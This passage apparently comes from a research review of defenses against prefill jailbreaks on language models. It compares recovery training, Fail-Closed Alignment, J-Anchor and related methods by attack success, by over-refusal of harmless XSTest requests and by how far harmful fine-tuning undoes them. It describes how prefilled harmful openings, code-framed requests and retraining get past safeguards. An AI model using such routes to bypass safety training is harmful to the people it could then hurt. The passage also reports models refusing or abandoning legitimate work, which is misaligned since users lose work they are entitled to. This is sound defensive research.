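They also tried matching the model's internal states on the request instead of matching its output. On Llama, two versions of this method left the difference at 46 and 50 points. A prefill doesn't change those states, so the training had almost nothing to correct.

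### Recognizing harm or recognizing openings

A model that passes these tests may have learned to detect harm at any point in a reply, or it may stop only after openings like those in its training. To tell these apart, a tester can use harmful openings that differ from those in training and are longer than any of them.

Brugere and colleagues used different wording for their training and test openings. But both sets consist of affirmative openings, so the test shows only that the training carries over to new phrases of the same general kind. The test is also fairly easy, since Struppek and colleagues found that a general phrase of agreement was much less effective than the best kind of prefill.

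The test of consistency training used new harmful requests and prefills from another source. But the training had covered 23 kinds of prefill, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a kind it wasn't trained on. The test also had only 50 requests, so even if the trained models complied with none of them, their true compliance rate could be almost 6%.

Fail-Closed Alignment offers cleaner evidence because its models were not trained on prefills and so cannot have memorized them. On three of the five models, prefills succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. On Llama3-8B they still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, and it accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 percentage points in the five-model average. Yet Llama3-8B was the best protected of the five against six attacks that change the request, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average. Evidently, learning to refuse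 a disguised request does not always teach a model to stop partway through a reply. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills.

Qi and colleagues trained a model on harmful beginnings of up to 100 tokens but tested it on beginnings of only up to 40, so their main results do not show whether it would stop after a beginning longer than those in its training. J-Anchor and *Any-Depth Alignment* worked after 500 tokens, but neither retrains the model. Their results suggest that a model retains enough information to stop that late, but do not show whether training alone would make it do so.

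J-Anchor's results are also harder to interpret on Gemma 4, where applying the same procedure along random directions reduced attack success to 0.3%, almost as low as with the refusal directions. The disturbance itself may have been enough to stop attacks on that model, although many attacks still succeeded with random directions on the other three.

J-Anchor's check on whether to act also runs before the model processes the supplied opening, so, like a monitor on the prompt, it may miss harm that is only in the opening.

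A stricter test would leave whole kinds of beginning out of the training, not just particular phrases. It could also place the harmful text later in the response, as Lyu and colleagues did when they inserted a harmful passage halfway through a refusal. Recovery examples put the harmful text first, so this would be a useful test of whether the training carries over.

### The cost to harmless use

For comparison, Coalson and Hong trained five models with Qi and colleagues' method. They then sent each model 50 harmless XSTest requests worded to sound dangerous and counted how many it answered.

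| Model | Original | Recovery training | Fail-Closed Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72% | 30% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% | 26% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 98% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 98% | 96% |

Recovery training made three of the models refuse most of these requests. It did not have this effect on Gemma2-9B, but it barely protected that model, lowering the average success rate of the six other attacks only from 47.5% to 39.6%. All five models still answered at least 95% of everyday instructions. The comparison probably makes Fail-Closed Alignment look better than it should, because its training included 200 other requests from XSTest.

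The two methods that act while the model runs also differ in how often they lead it to refuse harmless requests. On harmless requests from XSTest, J-Anchor raised the refusal rate by at most four percentage points on three models. Models using ADA-RK refused 38% to 48% of these requests, and those using ADA-LP refused between 8% and 60%, depending on the model. When J-Anchor ran without its initial check, Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%.

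These figures come from complete, harmless requests to which the model wrote its own opening. They don't measure how often a defense makes a model abandon harmless text that someone else began, which is the more obvious danger of teaching it to stop partway. A novelist may supply the start of a violent scene, or a translator half of an extremist pamphlet, and the right response may be to continue even though the beginning looks alarming.

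Even a very low error rate adds up over a long text. Imagine a model that wrongly breaks off at one token in 100,000, independently each time. The chance that it interrupts a 2,000-token reply is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A model trained to stop after a harmful beginning may also break off legitimate text that starts alarmingly, and a developer who measured only short answers would hardly notice. Training could include such legitimate beginnings with their proper continuations, similar to how Zhang and colleagues taught their models not to discard a safe reply and start over. Tests would need to count legitimate texts that the model breaks off separately from requests it refuses.

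### Owners can retrain the model

People who have a model's parameters can reverse recovery training by training the model again. Qi and colleagues found that their model lost less of its safety when they trained it further on harmless data, but training on harmful examples could still undo the protection.

After Brugere and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps, its average harm score was 0.727 with no defense and 0.717 with INSEP. None of the seven defenses they tried changed this score by more than 0.07. INSEP did much better against the parameter edits it was designed for, where the harm score under the worst attack was 0.146, compared with 0.832 without a defense.

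Qi and colleagues also proposed limiting the damage from further training by penalizing large changes to the model's first five output tokens. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time with this penalty and 88.9% without it. A company that retrains models for its customers can impose the penalty, but someone working on a private copy has no reason to use it. They can also leave out J-Anchor and *Any-Depth Alignment*, since both depend on the software that runs the model.

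These defenses are therefore most useful to a company that hosts a model and wants to keep accepting prefills. However, resistance built into the parameters still removes an easy attack on private copies.

### Unfinished code and pictures

The prefill tests above use written requests and openings, not unfinished programs or photographs to edit. Brugere and colleagues' survey of earlier evaluations lists one related test on code, of the defense DeepRefusal against the attack CodeAttack. DeepRefusal trains a model on prefills while suppressing the refusal direction, and CodeAttack presents harmful requests as code to complete. The survey records which attacks each defense was tested against, but not how well the defense worked.

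Recovery training may not carry over easily to uploaded code, because its examples put the harmful text in the model's own reply, while an uploaded program is part of the user's message. The model could still refuse from the first word of its reply if it recognizes what the program does. A long coding session is closer to the training examples, because the model has already written part of the work by the time the harm becomes clear. A developer could train the model to stop at that point and explain in the chat instead of writing a refusal into the file.

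Image editors that refine a whole picture in repeated steps have no next word where a refusal could begin. An equivalent method would have to teach the editor to abandon a picture partway through, when the picture may still be too rough to judge.
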